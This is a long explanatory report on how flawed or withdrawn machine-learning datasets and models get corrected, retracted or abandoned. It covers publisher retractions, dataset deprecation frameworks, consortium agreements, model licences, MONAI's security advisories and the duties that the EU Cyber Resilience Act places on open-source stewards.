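LAION could identify the bad entries in its dataset, but nobody can tell which labels are right in another widely used one. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* describes how Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, built it in 2019 by downloading children's photographs from websites about autism. He added pictures of other children for comparison and uploaded the collection to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets. It had more than 2,900 photographs, half of them labelled autistic. Researchers used it to train neural networks that were supposed to recognise autism from a child's face.

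Dorothy Bishop, a developmental neuropsychologist at Oxford, points out that nobody can confirm any of the diagnoses without identifying the children. The families had probably not agreed to let the pictures be used. Flaw B is easier to repair in this respect, because the hospital can check the patients' records.

By May 2022, Kaggle had removed the dataset for breaking its terms of service. Piosenka then put the files on Google Drive and posted the link in comments on Kaggle. More than three years later, the comments were still there, along with two apparent copies of the dataset from other users. They disappeared after The Transmitter asked Google about them.

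Springer Nature learned of the problem in autumn 2025, while looking into two papers for separate reasons. One drew attention because it used strange phrases in place of standard scientific terms, which can be a sign of machine-written text. The publisher then searched its whole catalogue for papers that used any version of the dataset, and warned other publishers.

Medical Brief, a health news site, and *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, give later retraction counts for several publishers. The research-integrity blog For Better Science lists two of the retractions at PLOS in *burt this bloke wont kaggle* (2026).

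| Publisher | Action on work that used the photographs |
|---|---|
| Springer Nature | 38 retractions, nearly all complete by March 2026; it planned to remove the text of 37 |
| IEEE | Expressions of concern on 25 articles |
| PLOS | At least two papers retracted and removed in December 2025 |
| Elsevier | Some articles retracted |
| Wiley | Two of three papers retracted, both in 2023 after an unrelated investigation |
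| Other publishers | Dozens of papers still available without any notice |

The Transmitter had found at least 90 publications that cited a version of the dataset, so the response covers most of the known papers, but it does not cover the trained networks. A publisher can retract an article, but it has no control over a model on the authors' computers or in an app. In its account, The Transmitter does not say what became of any of these models. Springer Nature leaves the title, the authors' names and the retraction note online even when it removes the text, so someone who has one of the models and knows which paper it came from can find out that the work is unreliable.

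Similar cases came to light in 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026), more than a dozen papers seem to have used fingerprint images that came without blood type information. A Kaggle dataset that researchers had used to train stroke detectors is closer to flaw B. Retraction Watch reports that the dataset contained pictures of film stars and of people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial drooping. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, matched four of the photographs to an old paper in a Canadian dental journal. The wrong labels were a danger to patients, but Kaggle took the dataset down only after Barnett persuaded the journal to complain about copyright.

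### How long people keep using withdrawn data

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan's *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021) is the most thorough study of what happens after a dataset is withdrawn. They analysed 946 papers that cited three collections of images of people, or datasets and models derived from them. The makers of two of the collections had withdrawn them in 2019 after critics raised privacy concerns. These were Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, which had about 10 million pictures of 100,000 people, and DukeMTMC, which consisted of video recorded on Duke University's campus.

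| After the withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Available on two archive sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets with the original images | 5 available | 2 available |
| GitHub repositories with trained models | 20 available | None found |
| Uses in papers from 2020, in a sample of a fifth of citing papers | 54 | 73 |

Removing the original dataset did little to stop people using the data in either case. Peng and colleagues could not find a copy of the full DukeMTMC dataset, but researchers kept using the data, mostly through a derivative with cropped pictures of individual people. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng and colleagues had counted at least 135 papers that used the Duke data after the takedown.

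The makers had also given users little reason to stop using the datasets. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of the creators of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking the university's ethics rules, but did so in the student newspaper, where few users of the data would see it. Taking both websites offline also removed the official licence terms, including Microsoft's ban on passing on the dataset or its derivatives, which might have limited the copying.

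Models trained on a dataset also did not always keep its restrictions. Microsoft had limited MS-Celeb-1M to non-commercial research, but only three of 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on it had the same restriction. The other 18 used licences that permit commercial use. Peng and colleagues consider their counts minimums because they know of no systematic way to find every derivative and did not study use outside published research.

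A count of papers that use withdrawn data includes some that try to measure or reduce the harm. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) studied how being in a training set affects a person's chance of being recognised, using a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M that a group at Imperial College London had offered for a 2019 competition. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that researchers also used the withdrawn pictures to build new datasets for testing fairness.

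Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023), in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, searched GitHub for the names of withdrawn datasets and found no systems that used them, a sign that use might be falling. But a search by name would miss a model trained on a derivative with a different name, and derivatives account for most of the use that Peng and colleagues found.

One such derivative, MS1MV2, was still in use in October 2026. *How Private is Private?* (2026) used it and another withdrawn face dataset, MegaFace, to test methods of hiding people's identities in pictures. The paper discusses the lack of consent. It also argues that none of the licences forbids what it releases, including lists of files and identity codes. Readers will find that hard to check because the official Microsoft licence is offline.

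### Corrections that do not reach the copies

People may keep using MS-Celeb-1M because they disagree with the withdrawal or never heard a reason for it. A case in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) suggests that plain mistakes are no easier to fix, even though nobody wants wrong labels. A German bank's customer records have been a standard exercise for credit-scoring programs since 1994, but the documentation mixed up the meaning of eight variables. For housing, the code 3 means that customers own their home, but the documentation said it meant they live rent-free.

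The statistician Ulrike Groemping found the original publications, worked out the right codes and donated a corrected dataset to the same repository in 2019. Researchers have nonetheless widely used the old one. Groemping had not made the original dataset, which shows that an outsider can make this kind of repair if the evidence survives. But the outsider's version starts as one more dataset on the site, and users have to find out that it replaces the one they know.

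Training data for language models has the same problem on a larger scale. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) searched peS2o, a public collection of research papers for training language models, for the titles of 38,422 scientific papers retracted before December 2022. It found about 12,200, roughly one in three. In health and biology, it found nearly half. For 79% of a sample of the papers it found, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

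The figures should be read with some caution. The matching method fell short of the standard set for its first check, although a larger check found 145 of 150 matches correct. An AI model did the reading and classifying, with very little human review. Retraction does not always mean the findings are false. Only 27% of the notices cited errors or unreliable results, while others concerned matters such as plagiarism or duplicate publication. Gracia also did not show that the retracted papers make a model's answers worse.

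Information about which papers had been retracted was easy to get. In a separate test, Gracia looked up 400 randomly chosen retracted papers in OpenAlex, a public index of research. The index had 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted. Even so, other works cited 53% of the 397 papers a year or more after their retraction.

Another of Gracia's experiments suggests that labels can make a large difference. Five language models saw the original and corrected wording of passages from EU law and had to say which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each passage had its date and a note saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. These labels were in the question, so labels in training data may work less well. But adding them would take dataset builders little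 work, because publishers and indexes already provide machine-readable retraction notices.

### What a proper withdrawal would include

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) examined six datasets that their makers had withdrawn or altered after criticism. Only the team behind Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures, some with racist and misogynist labels, told users to stop using the data and delete their copies. Three of the other datasets disappeared from their websites with no explanation posted there.

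The framework asks whoever withdraws a dataset to publish a report with six parts:

- the reasons, including who is at risk
- a plan for restricting access, telling users and dealing with derivatives
- a way to appeal
- a timeline
- rules for later access, for instance by historians or courts
- a check by conferences that new papers do not use the dataset

Each dataset would also have a permanent identifier, and a central public register would list its status. Runway's statement about Stable Diffusion 1.5 would not meet the first requirement.

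Users need time to adapt and appeal, but LAION could not leave links to child abuse images online while it heard objections. Luccioni and colleagues allow for faster action when the harm is urgent. They also accept that lawyers may stop a maintainer from giving its full reasons, because they could be read as an admission of liability. Omitting them would weaken the part of the report that users need most, though a maintainer can usually say which entries are wrong without discussing who was at fault.

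The framework also assumes that someone will write the report. Dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that creating datasets already earns little credit, and that a duty of lifelong care might put people off sharing data at all. Peng and colleagues respond by separating blame from responsibility. They divide the work among creators, conference committees and users, because someone who did not cause a harm may still be well placed to reduce it. Two years after Luccioni and colleagues published their framework, Longjohn and colleagues wrote that there was still no standard process for withdrawing a dataset. They want hosting sites to provide one and to keep a lasting page with the notice at the dataset's old address.

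### Who may retire an abandoned dataset?

Sometimes nobody is left to write the notice. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Benchmarks contain errors too. The paper cites a finding that 57% of the virology questions examined in MMLU, a popular test of knowledge, were flawed.

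One paper proposes letting government agencies, industry groups and public-interest organisations deprecate a benchmark if its developers have gone or if outsiders are better placed to judge it. These bodies would consult the original developers where possible and publish lists of benchmarks that people should no longer use for a given purpose, with reasons and a contact person. The developers could appeal and propose to fix the faulty part instead. Independent experts would sit on a review board. In the paper's example, the EU's AI Office keeps such a list for tests of dangerous capabilities and notifies national authorities.

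An outside body needs no passwords to do this, since it only publishes a judgment. For the tumour data, a radiology society could warn that scans from one type of machine have unreliable labels, even if the hospital had closed its research group. The society could not correct the labels or remove the files. Competitors or campaigners might also use such lists against datasets they dislike, which is a good reason for the appeal and the review board.

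Retiring a benchmark is much easier than retiring training data. Researchers can run the same models on a new test the next day because the models were not trained on the old one. If a training dataset turns out to be bad, every model trained on it is suspect.

A regulator can sometimes order a company to delete models as well as data. Luccioni and colleagues describe a settlement in which the US Federal Trade Commission required Ever, a photo-storage company, to delete certain users' pictures along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. But Ever had trained those models itself, and such an order is much harder to apply when strangers have downloaded the data and trained models that nobody has listed.

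### When the maintainer knows who has the data

Most of these problems come from not knowing who has a copy. With controlled access, researchers apply for the data, explain what they want it for and sign an agreement before they get it. Peng and colleagues recommend deciding access to riskier datasets case by case. Luccioni and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a hypothetical dataset of faces whose makers kept the email address of everyone who downloaded it. When the makers withdraw the dataset, they can email everyone on that list, ask them to stop using the data and give them someone to contact.

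Re-LAION-5B is gated on Hugging Face, so LAION has a list of recipients it can warn if another problem is found. The list will not stay complete, because the dataset's open licence lets recipients share the data with others.

Controlled access could also make it easier to send out corrections. If the hospital had shared its scans this way, it could send every recipient the numbers of the mislabelled scans, and the contract could require them to reply. The contract could also require recipients to say which models they had trained on the scans. That would produce a list of affected models, which no one has for LAION-5B or the autism photographs.

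This arrangement is weakest for trained models, which people may apply to new patients for years after training ends. An agreement that covers only the data does not settle whether its recipients must retrain or withdraw a model after a correction. Even a clear clause would bind only those who signed it, and once the university publishes the tumour model's weights, anyone can download them without having promised the hospital anything.

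## Who decides when several institutions built the model?

People who download the tumour model have promised the hospital nothing, but its five makers have probably signed a contract with one another to divide the work and the money. A contract written to start a project may barely cover a flaw found two years after release.

### How a joint project divides authority

A consortium agreement is the contract between research partners. It sets out each partner's tasks and usually creates a committee to settle disputes. Suppose the tumour project's agreement required the hospital to deliver labelled scans by a certain date. The hospital delivered them and the committee approved the work. When flaw B appears, the hospital has already met its obligations, and the agreement doesn't assign anyone to correct the labels.

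Ownership of the results can also prevent a repair. Partners can each own what they made, but training combines everyone's contributions in the same weights, so the partners may own the weights jointly. If the agreement requires all owners to approve a new release, any of them can block a repair. The company might do so because admitting the fault could hurt sales of its other products. The hospital may also have allowed its scans to be used only for the original project, in which case the universities have no right to retrain on the corrected scans.

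The licence is the project's contract with everyone outside it. It sets out what they may do with the model but rarely specifies who will repair it.

Access to the repository can matter more than any of these documents. Whoever can log in to the download page can replace the weights or post a warning. If the only researcher with publishing rights has changed jobs, the five partners might agree on a repair but be unable to publish it. The university could ask the hub for help, but it would have to show that the account belonged to the project, which is harder if the researcher opened it in their own name.

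These problems get worse when the grant ends. Staff leave, the laboratory gives the computing time to other projects, and the committee stops meeting. If the consortium agreement expires at the same time, there is no meeting at which to decide which of five possible owners is responsible for a flaw found a month later.

MNE, which makes free software for analysing recordings of brain activity, avoids the password problem by sharing access. Its *Project Governance* gives every member of the Steering Council the passwords and the right to merge code changes, so others still have access when one member leaves. The council also decides how often to release new versions and writes funding proposals. A similar council could post a warning about the tumour model at once, but it would still need the hospital's scans and the laboratory's computers to repair flaw B.

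### What three projects have put in writing

BigScience, an open research collaboration, made BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. A later collaboration, BigCode, made StarCoder, which writes computer code. NVIDIA and King's College London started MONAI, a medical-imaging toolkit that also offers more than 40 pretrained models. MONAI's *The community behind medical imaging AI* now counts more than 30 institutions.

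The table is based on BLOOM's licence, BigCode's published answers about its own licence, and MONAI's security policy and public pages.

| Question | BLOOM | StarCoder | MONAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can publish a new version? | The "Licensor", meaning the participants of BigScience | Nobody named | A developers' group coordinates the code; its leads work at NVIDIA and King's College London |
| Is there a security contact? | None in the licence | An email address for reports of malware in the training data | Private reports through GitHub |
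| How long will support last? | No period in the licence | No period given | No period in the security policy |
| Must users update? | They must make "reasonable efforts" | No | No |
| What happens when funding ends? | Nothing in the licence | Nothing in the answers | Bylaws keep the code open and free |

Despite these gaps, the partners may have settled the matter in unpublished agreements, since a licence is an odd place to promise support. But an outsider who finds a flaw cannot use those agreements to work out whom to tell.

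BLOOM's licensor is particularly hard to identify. BigScience (2022) defines the licensor broadly enough to include anyone who may have rights in the model or who distributes it. The RAIL Initiative, which develops licences of this type, names two BigScience working groups that make decisions about the licence. Users can learn from this who can change the licence terms, but not who can replace the model's weights.

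BigCode has a clearer process for one kind of flaw, malware in the training data. An antivirus program found 142 harmful files in The Stack, the dataset used to train StarCoder. BigCode marked these files, warned developers about using them, and asked anyone who found more malware to email the project. It also advised users to scan the data themselves, since antivirus programs may not detect some malware until after a dataset's release.

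MONAI has the most developed arrangements of the three. Its advisory board sets the overall direction, and a separate developers' group, according to MONAI, oversees technical decisions and code quality. Two of that group's leads work at NVIDIA and one at King's College London. A speaker interviewed in Computer Vision News (2025) says the bylaws guarantee that the toolkit will always be open source and free. If both founders left, others could therefore fork the code and repair it, but the guarantee does not fund that work.

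### How MONAI handled its security advisories

MONAI has had several real cases of flaw A. Two advisories about unsafe loading became public on 8 September 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025) describes a script that loaded a model file with a weights-only setting, while other code still used insecure methods. The other advisory concerned a function that automatically unpickled certain data. MONAI (2025) released version 1.5.1 two weeks later, and its *What's new in 1.5.1* lists fixes for three advisories.

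The project had no security policy file until then, and the checklist for the same release includes an item to create one. Under MONAI's *Security Policy*, anyone who finds a flaw should report it privately through GitHub. The project aims to acknowledge reports within 72 hours and promises not to disclose a vulnerability until a fix "has been developed and released".

MONAI did not keep that promise in the next two cases. In January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-9rg3-9pvr-6p27* (2026) described a flaw in a function that downloads and unpacks archives. The function did not check where it put the extracted files, so a malicious archive could write files outside the intended folder. The advisory was public for 23 days before MONAI released the fix in version 1.5.2. Some users may have been able to fix their own copies sooner, because NVD's *CVE-2026-21851* (2026) links to the code change.

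The 7 April advisory wrongly treated version 1.5.2 as the fix for a pickle flaw. According to Kodem, it had cited the January archive fix, which had nothing to do with pickle. MONAI's *What's new in 1.5.2* lists only the archive fix, so comparing the two documents would have exposed the mistake. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting monai package* (2026), a commercial database entry dated 8 April, instead stated that no fixed version existed.

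| Advisory public | Flaw | Release with the fix | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | Unsafe loading of model files and pickled data | 1.5.1, on 22 September 2025 | 14 |
| 6 January 2026 | Archives could write files outside their folder | 1.5.2, on 29 January 2026 | 23 |
| 7 April 2026 | Unsafe pickle loading in another component | 1.6.0, on 11 June 2026 | 65 |

The wait in spring 2026 was the most serious, because users who followed the advisory believed they were safe. The developers had some warning, because their checklist for the September release already included a request to remove pickle from MONAI altogether. The person who reported the mistake had run a successful test attack on version 1.5.2. If MONAI had run such a test before publishing the advisory, it would have found the mistake itself. CISA's guide similarly recommends letting the finder check the fix.

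MONAI's eventual repair was broader than the advisory required. Version 1.6.0 replaced pickle in the affected component, stopped another function from loading pickled data by default, and fixed a third part of the toolkit where attackers could insert commands. The release also ended support for Python 3.9 and for PyTorch versions before 2.8, although MONAI's maintainers expect older PyTorch versions to keep working. A hospital that wanted only the security fix might therefore have to update and retest other software too. A project that promises to support old versions for a set period can send such users a smaller fix.

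Other people's code can also stay tied to much older versions. On 6 January 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updating service, proposed that the owner of one repository update MONAI from version 0.4.0 to 1.5.1 (*Bump monai from 0.4.0 to 1.5.1*, 2026). The repository may contain finished research that nobody runs, in which case the old version does little harm. The advisory about the archive flaw happened to come out on the same day as the proposal, so the suggested version already needed a repair.

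### Can a licence make people update?

MONAI uses Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that lets users keep an old version. Paragraph 7 of BLOOM's licence, by contrast, requires users to "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model".

The RAIL Initiative explains that BigScience wrote the licence paragraph with critical failures in mind, so that users of a dangerous version would have to try to move to one without the fault. But the paragraph does not mention failures or safety, so some people read it as a duty to adopt every new version at their own expense, even one that worked less well. Yannic Kilcher, who makes educational videos about machine learning, proposed a revised licence called OpenRAIL++-M, whose main change was to remove this duty. BigCode also left it out of StarCoder's licence.

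The objection is good, especially for scientific models. Researchers may need an old version to reproduce a published result. A manufacturer that has tested one version on patients' scans cannot assume that the next will be as accurate on every machine. "Reasonable efforts" might excuse both, but only if a court or the licensor agreed.

The clause also does little about derivatives. Anyone who modifies BLOOM has accepted its licence and is bound by paragraph 7. However, the licence defines "Model" and "Derivatives of the Model" separately, and the duty is to use the latest version of the Model. The paragraph doesn't require anyone to rebuild a derivative on the new weights.

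The update clause in paragraph 7 probably does not bind people who use only a derivative and never BLOOM itself. Those who modify BLOOM must pass on a copy of the original licence, which contains the clause, but they may set their own terms for the derivative. Those terms must include the use restrictions in paragraph 5, which ban purposes such as harassment and impersonation, but need not include paragraph 7.

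Paragraph 7 also reserves the licensor's right to update the model "through electronic means" and restrict its use remotely. This right has little effect once people have downloaded the weights. BigCode says its own model has no built-in mechanism for remote restriction, although a service that runs the model for users can cancel their access keys.

Enforcement is uncertain even for the restrictions that modifiers must pass on. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell examined a later version of the licence with similar wording. He points out that modifiers must include the restrictions as an "enforceable provision", but the licence does not specify who can enforce them. It might be the modifier, the original developers, or a person harmed by misuse. Nor is it clear whether a modifier must act against users who break the rules, or whether the original developers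 could sue a modifier who does nothing.

Mitchell compares this with a lawsuit by the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, against the television maker Vizio. The Conservancy argued that it could enforce a software licence it was not a party to because it had bought the televisions. A clinic might need a similar argument to enforce an update clause against the maker of a derivative, and its case would be weaker if the derivative's licence never included that clause.

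Licensors have options outside the courts. The RAIL Initiative suggests first contacting the person who broke the terms, then asking the hosting platform to consider removing the model. This could work against a derivative on the same hub as the original, but not against a copy inside a scanner.

### What users get in return

BLOOM's licence requires users to try to adopt the latest version, but nobody promises to make one. BigScience provides the model "as is", with no warranty that it suits any purpose. Users alone decide whether it is appropriate to use, and they accept the risks. Under the licence, contributors are not liable to users for damages unless they have agreed to be in writing or the law requires it, as it might for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

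Such terms are common in open licences. A university might never publish a model if every download created a duty to maintain it for life. Statutory duties can override contract terms, but where none applies, a user who wants dependable repairs may have to pay for them. Anyone who redistributes BLOOM may sell support or a warranty, provided they do so in their own name and protect the other contributors against resulting claims. The company in the tumour project could sell the scanner manufacturer a maintenance contract on similar terms, but no one would be obliged to help clinics using a free derivative.

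The tumour project could not use BLOOM's licence unchanged, because the licence forbids using the model to interpret medical results. The project could write its own restrictions, including one against using the model on the machines affected by flaw B. But under BLOOM's terms, permission to use a released version is irrevocable, so a restriction added later would bind only people who received the model under the new licence. The RAIL Initiative says that someone who has fixed a limitation must ask the licensor for a separate licence before using the model for the restricted purpose. If the project had closed, someone who had fixed the model might have no licensor to ask.

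### The clauses the tumour project needed

Before releasing the model, the five partners could have added six clauses to their consortium agreement:

- **Steward:** The university that posts the model appoints a named person to receive reports, investigate them and publish warnings. The address for reports belongs to the project and remains the same when the person changes.
- **Deputy:** Someone at a different partner has the same passwords and takes over when the steward is away or does not respond within two working days.
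- **Emergency authority:** The steward or deputy may publish a warning and withdraw the model without asking the other partners. The partners review the decision within 14 days and can reverse it by majority vote.
- **Budget:** The partners set aside money, computing time and staff for five years after release. The hospital keeps the scans and agrees to correct the labels if necessary.
- **Register of users:** People who download the model give a contact address and say whether they plan to modify it or build it into a product.
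- **Handover:** Before the grant ends or the steward leaves, a named successor receives the passwords, training code and register. If nobody accepts the role, the steward publishes a notice that support has ended.

The time limits are only examples, but each clause should include one. Otherwise the deputy cannot tell when to step in.

Partners are most likely to argue about the emergency authority. The company might worry that a competitor could damage it with a false report, and the hospital might want its lawyers to approve every public statement about its labels. The 14-day review addresses some of these concerns. The clause must cover warnings as well as withdrawal, because taking down the page does not help clinics that already use the model. A short warning can name the affected machine and advise clinics to rely on radiologists when using it, without saying who caused the fault. A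 majority vote also prevents one partner from keeping the model offline indefinitely. PHP's security team learned this after its search for consensus delayed a repair for months.

The budget need not be large. Retraining on 64 GPUs for five days would use 7,680 GPU-hours and cost about $31,000 at $4 per GPU-hour, the rate Maiwald and colleagues used in their estimates. Checking the labels and retesting the model on every type of machine might cost more, because radiologists would have to do much of the work. The laboratory could promise computing time instead of money. The research agency would probably have to approve any spending after the grant ended, so the partners should ask before they sign.

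A register would have a serious gap because it could miss the scanner manufacturer, which built its product on a derivative and might never have visited the university's page. The university would have the modifier's address, and the modifier might have the manufacturer's. The project's licence should therefore require modifiers to forward safety warnings to their users and to require the same of anyone who builds on their version. To address misuse, Mitchell suggests requiring downstream developers to report suspected violations to the original developers. The tumour project could extend this requirement to suspected flaws, which would give a clinic's complaint to the manufacturer a better chance of reaching the hospital.

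BigCode's licence also requires people who share a modified StarCoder to provide documentation of the same or better quality and to describe what they changed. A similar rule would keep the tumour model's known limitations documented as others built on it. It would not cover limitations the university discovered after a modifier had copied the model card, so the duty to forward warnings also matters.

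The licence could also include a narrower version of BLOOM's update clause that would apply only when the steward published a safety notice naming the affected versions and uses. Users would then have 30 days to install a repair, make their own, or stop the affected use. A clinic with no machines of the affected type could keep the old version, and a manufacturer could switch off the AI score for those machines while it tested the new weights. This would address the main objection to BigScience's wording, since nobody would have to adopt a new version just because it was new. Modifiers would have to include the clause in their own terms, as they already must with BLOOM's use restrictions, and the licence should state that the university can enforce it against them.

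## Who does the law oblige to fix or report a flaw?

A consortium agreement binds only the partners who signed it. Legislation can bind everyone else, but it places most duties on companies that sell products. A university that gives a model away usually has few or no legal duties to repair it.

Europe's most detailed rules on repairing software are in the Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027.

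### Four roles under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Act treats free software differently depending on who publishes it and why. Free software here means software with public source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it.

| Role | Who has it | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Whoever markets a product under its own name as a commercial activity | Secure design, repairs during a support period, reports of attacks | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
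| Open-source software steward | An organisation that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use, but does not market it | A security policy, cooperation with authorities, some reports | None |
| Maintainer outside commercial activity | An individual who publishes free software, or an organisation that does so without sustained support | None | None |
| Contributor | Someone who supplies code but does not control releases | None | None |

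The European Commission published guidance on these roles on 27 July 2026. It is not binding, but Jones Day, in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), expects national authorities to follow it. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance makes free software the responsibility of whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. In the tumour project, that is probably the university, and the other four partners are contributors. This would be less clear if a committee of all five had to approve each release.

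The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) adds that technical permission to change the code does not make someone responsible. A researcher who merely has the password therefore has no duties under the Act.

In one example in the draft, which closely resembles the tumour project, a non-profit publishes a free component, research grants pay for its upkeep, and manufacturers build it into their products. The non-profit is an open-source software steward because it supports the component over time. A university that published a model's weights and then stopped supporting it would probably have no duties, so the Act places more duties on those who maintain a model than on those who abandon it. The Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group, complains that the final guidance does not clearly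 exempt organisations that give only incidental support.

A register of users could complicate the university's position. The draft does not count software as free if people can get the source code only on restricted or conditional terms, and compulsory registration might be such a condition. The Act also treats a demand for personal data as a possible sign of commercial activity, unless the data are used only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. The university should therefore use the register only for warnings. Even then, a warning about missed tumours does not clearly fall within the exception, though an authority would be unlikely to call it commercial.

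Model hubs mostly escape these duties, because hosting software does not by itself count as putting it on the market.

### What manufacturers must do

If a company builds the tumour model into a program for counting tumours in laboratory mice and sells the program to research institutes, the Cyber Resilience Act applies because the program is not a medical device. The company is the program's manufacturer under the Act.

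Article 13(5) requires the company to check that components from other people, including free ones, do not make the product insecure. The company could look at a component's history of security updates, search vulnerability databases or run its own tests. Any of these checks might reveal flaw A.

After release, the company must deal with vulnerabilities in the whole product, including its components, throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. It must normally provide security updates for free and, where technically feasible, separately from new features. The company may limit fixes to its latest version if customers can move to it at no extra cost.

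Under Article 13(6), when the company finds a flaw in someone else's component, it must tell whoever makes or maintains the component, repair the flaw in its own product, and share any fix it has developed. The Cybersecurity Coalition reports that the final guidance lets companies do this through existing disclosure channels.

This duty would help a shared model most, but it only requires passing information upstream. If the company had used a derivative, it would have to tell the derivative's maker, who might have no duty to tell the university. The university would not have to accept the fix or send it to the makers of the other derivatives.

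### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

Only the reporting duties for manufacturers have applied so far, since 11 September 2026. They cover actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning those for which there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used them in a system without the owner's permission. The manufacturer must send:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation
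- a fuller notification within 72 hours, with any measures that users can take
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available

The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. CMS, a law firm, lists the deadline for the final report simply as 14 days, but that period starts only when a remedy exists, so a manufacturer that never finds one has no deadline for that report.

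The first two deadlines depend on when the manufacturer "becomes aware". cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) explains that this happens when an initial assessment gives a reasonable degree of certainty. The platform does not yet record that moment for exploited vulnerabilities, so manufacturers need their own records to prove they reported on time.

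The requirement for evidence of an attack excludes most flaws. In the dispute over the PHP embargo, one side saw attacks and the other saw only probing. Under this requirement, a manufacturer with PHP in its product would have had to report attacks but not probing.

Severe security incidents have the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, and a final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. An incident can count as severe if it could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's network.

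Until December 2027, the Act therefore obliges a manufacturer to report an exploited flaw but not to repair it. The repair duties will not cover products on the market by then unless someone substantially modifies them. The reporting duties apply to old products as well.

### What stewards must do, and from when

Article 24 requires an open-source software steward to have a documented policy that encourages secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities, and to cooperate with authorities that ask for help, but the steward does not have to write a patch.

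A steward's reporting duties depend on the support it provides. Under the Commission's draft, stewards that offer only non-technical help, such as managing a project's brand, have no duty to report. Stewards that run a project's servers must report severe incidents affecting those servers, and stewards involved in development, such as by employing the project's developers, must report exploited vulnerabilities. The draft also expects stewards involved in development to inform users about those vulnerabilities. That goes further than Article 24(3), which requires stewards to inform users only about incidents affecting the systems they provide for development.

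Secondary sources disagree about when this reporting starts. Sorena, a compliance website, gives 11 September 2026, because Article 24 refers to the reporting rules in Article 14, which apply from that date. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA* gives 11 December 2027 for all of Article 24.

The law is better read as starting stewards' reporting duties on the later date. Article 71 brings forward only Article 14 and a chapter about the bodies that assess products. Article 14 names only manufacturers, and stewards have reporting duties only under Article 24, which Article 71 does not bring forward. An introductory paragraph mentions September 2026 for reporting in general, which is the best argument for the earlier date, but introductory paragraphs cannot override the articles. The European Commission's page on open source gives no separate date for stewards. Stewards can report voluntarily before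 their duties begin, and authorities cannot fine them for failing to report even afterward.

### Are weights software?

The Act defines software as the part of an electronic system "which consists of computer code". The Commission's draft describes code as instructions in a programming language or in the binary form a processor runs. Weights in a Safetensors file are only numbers, so on a narrow reading they are not software. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* reads the definition broadly, to cover any code that enables people to give orders to a computer. Even this reading fits the code that loads the weights better than the weights themselves. A pickle file does contain instructions, so flaw A should count as a software flaw on either reading.

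The company selling the mouse program must make the whole product secure, so it cannot ignore an attack that works through the weights. But Articles 13(5) and 13(6) concern components, which the Act defines as software or hardware. If weights are neither, a company that found a backdoor in them might not have to tell the university.

An authority could avoid this result by treating the weights and their loading code as one component, since neither is much use alone. The draft similarly treats a printer and its separately downloaded drivers as one product. Orrick notes that the Commission may address the overlap with the EU's AI Act in later guidance. The Cyber Resilience Act generally does not cover models that people use only on someone else's servers, unless a product needs them to function and its manufacturer is responsible for them.

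### Does fine-tuning make someone a manufacturer?

Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's duties, at least for the part affected. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes its intended purpose. CMS calls fine-tuning a "strong indicator" of a substantial modification.

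That is too strong as a general rule. The test in the Commission's draft is whether a change creates new ways to attack the product, or makes an attack more likely or more harmful, not how large the change is. Fine-tuning a model to read images from another type of machine may do none of these things, but fine-tuning it to recommend treatments would change its purpose and probably count.

The definition also covers only changes to a product already on the market. A free research model may never have been on the market in this sense, and most of the 40 modifiers do not supply their versions commercially. A company that sells a derivative under its own name is a manufacturer however little it changed the model. The indicator therefore matters mainly to companies that fine-tune and resell a commercial model.

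Repairs seldom cause difficulty, because the guidance does not generally treat security updates as substantial modifications. One exception in the draft is an encryption program whose maker responds to a flaw by moving the encryption from users' computers to its own servers. A company that moved the tumour model to its servers so that it could withdraw bad versions might also be making a substantial modification.

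### Are missed tumours a cybersecurity matter?

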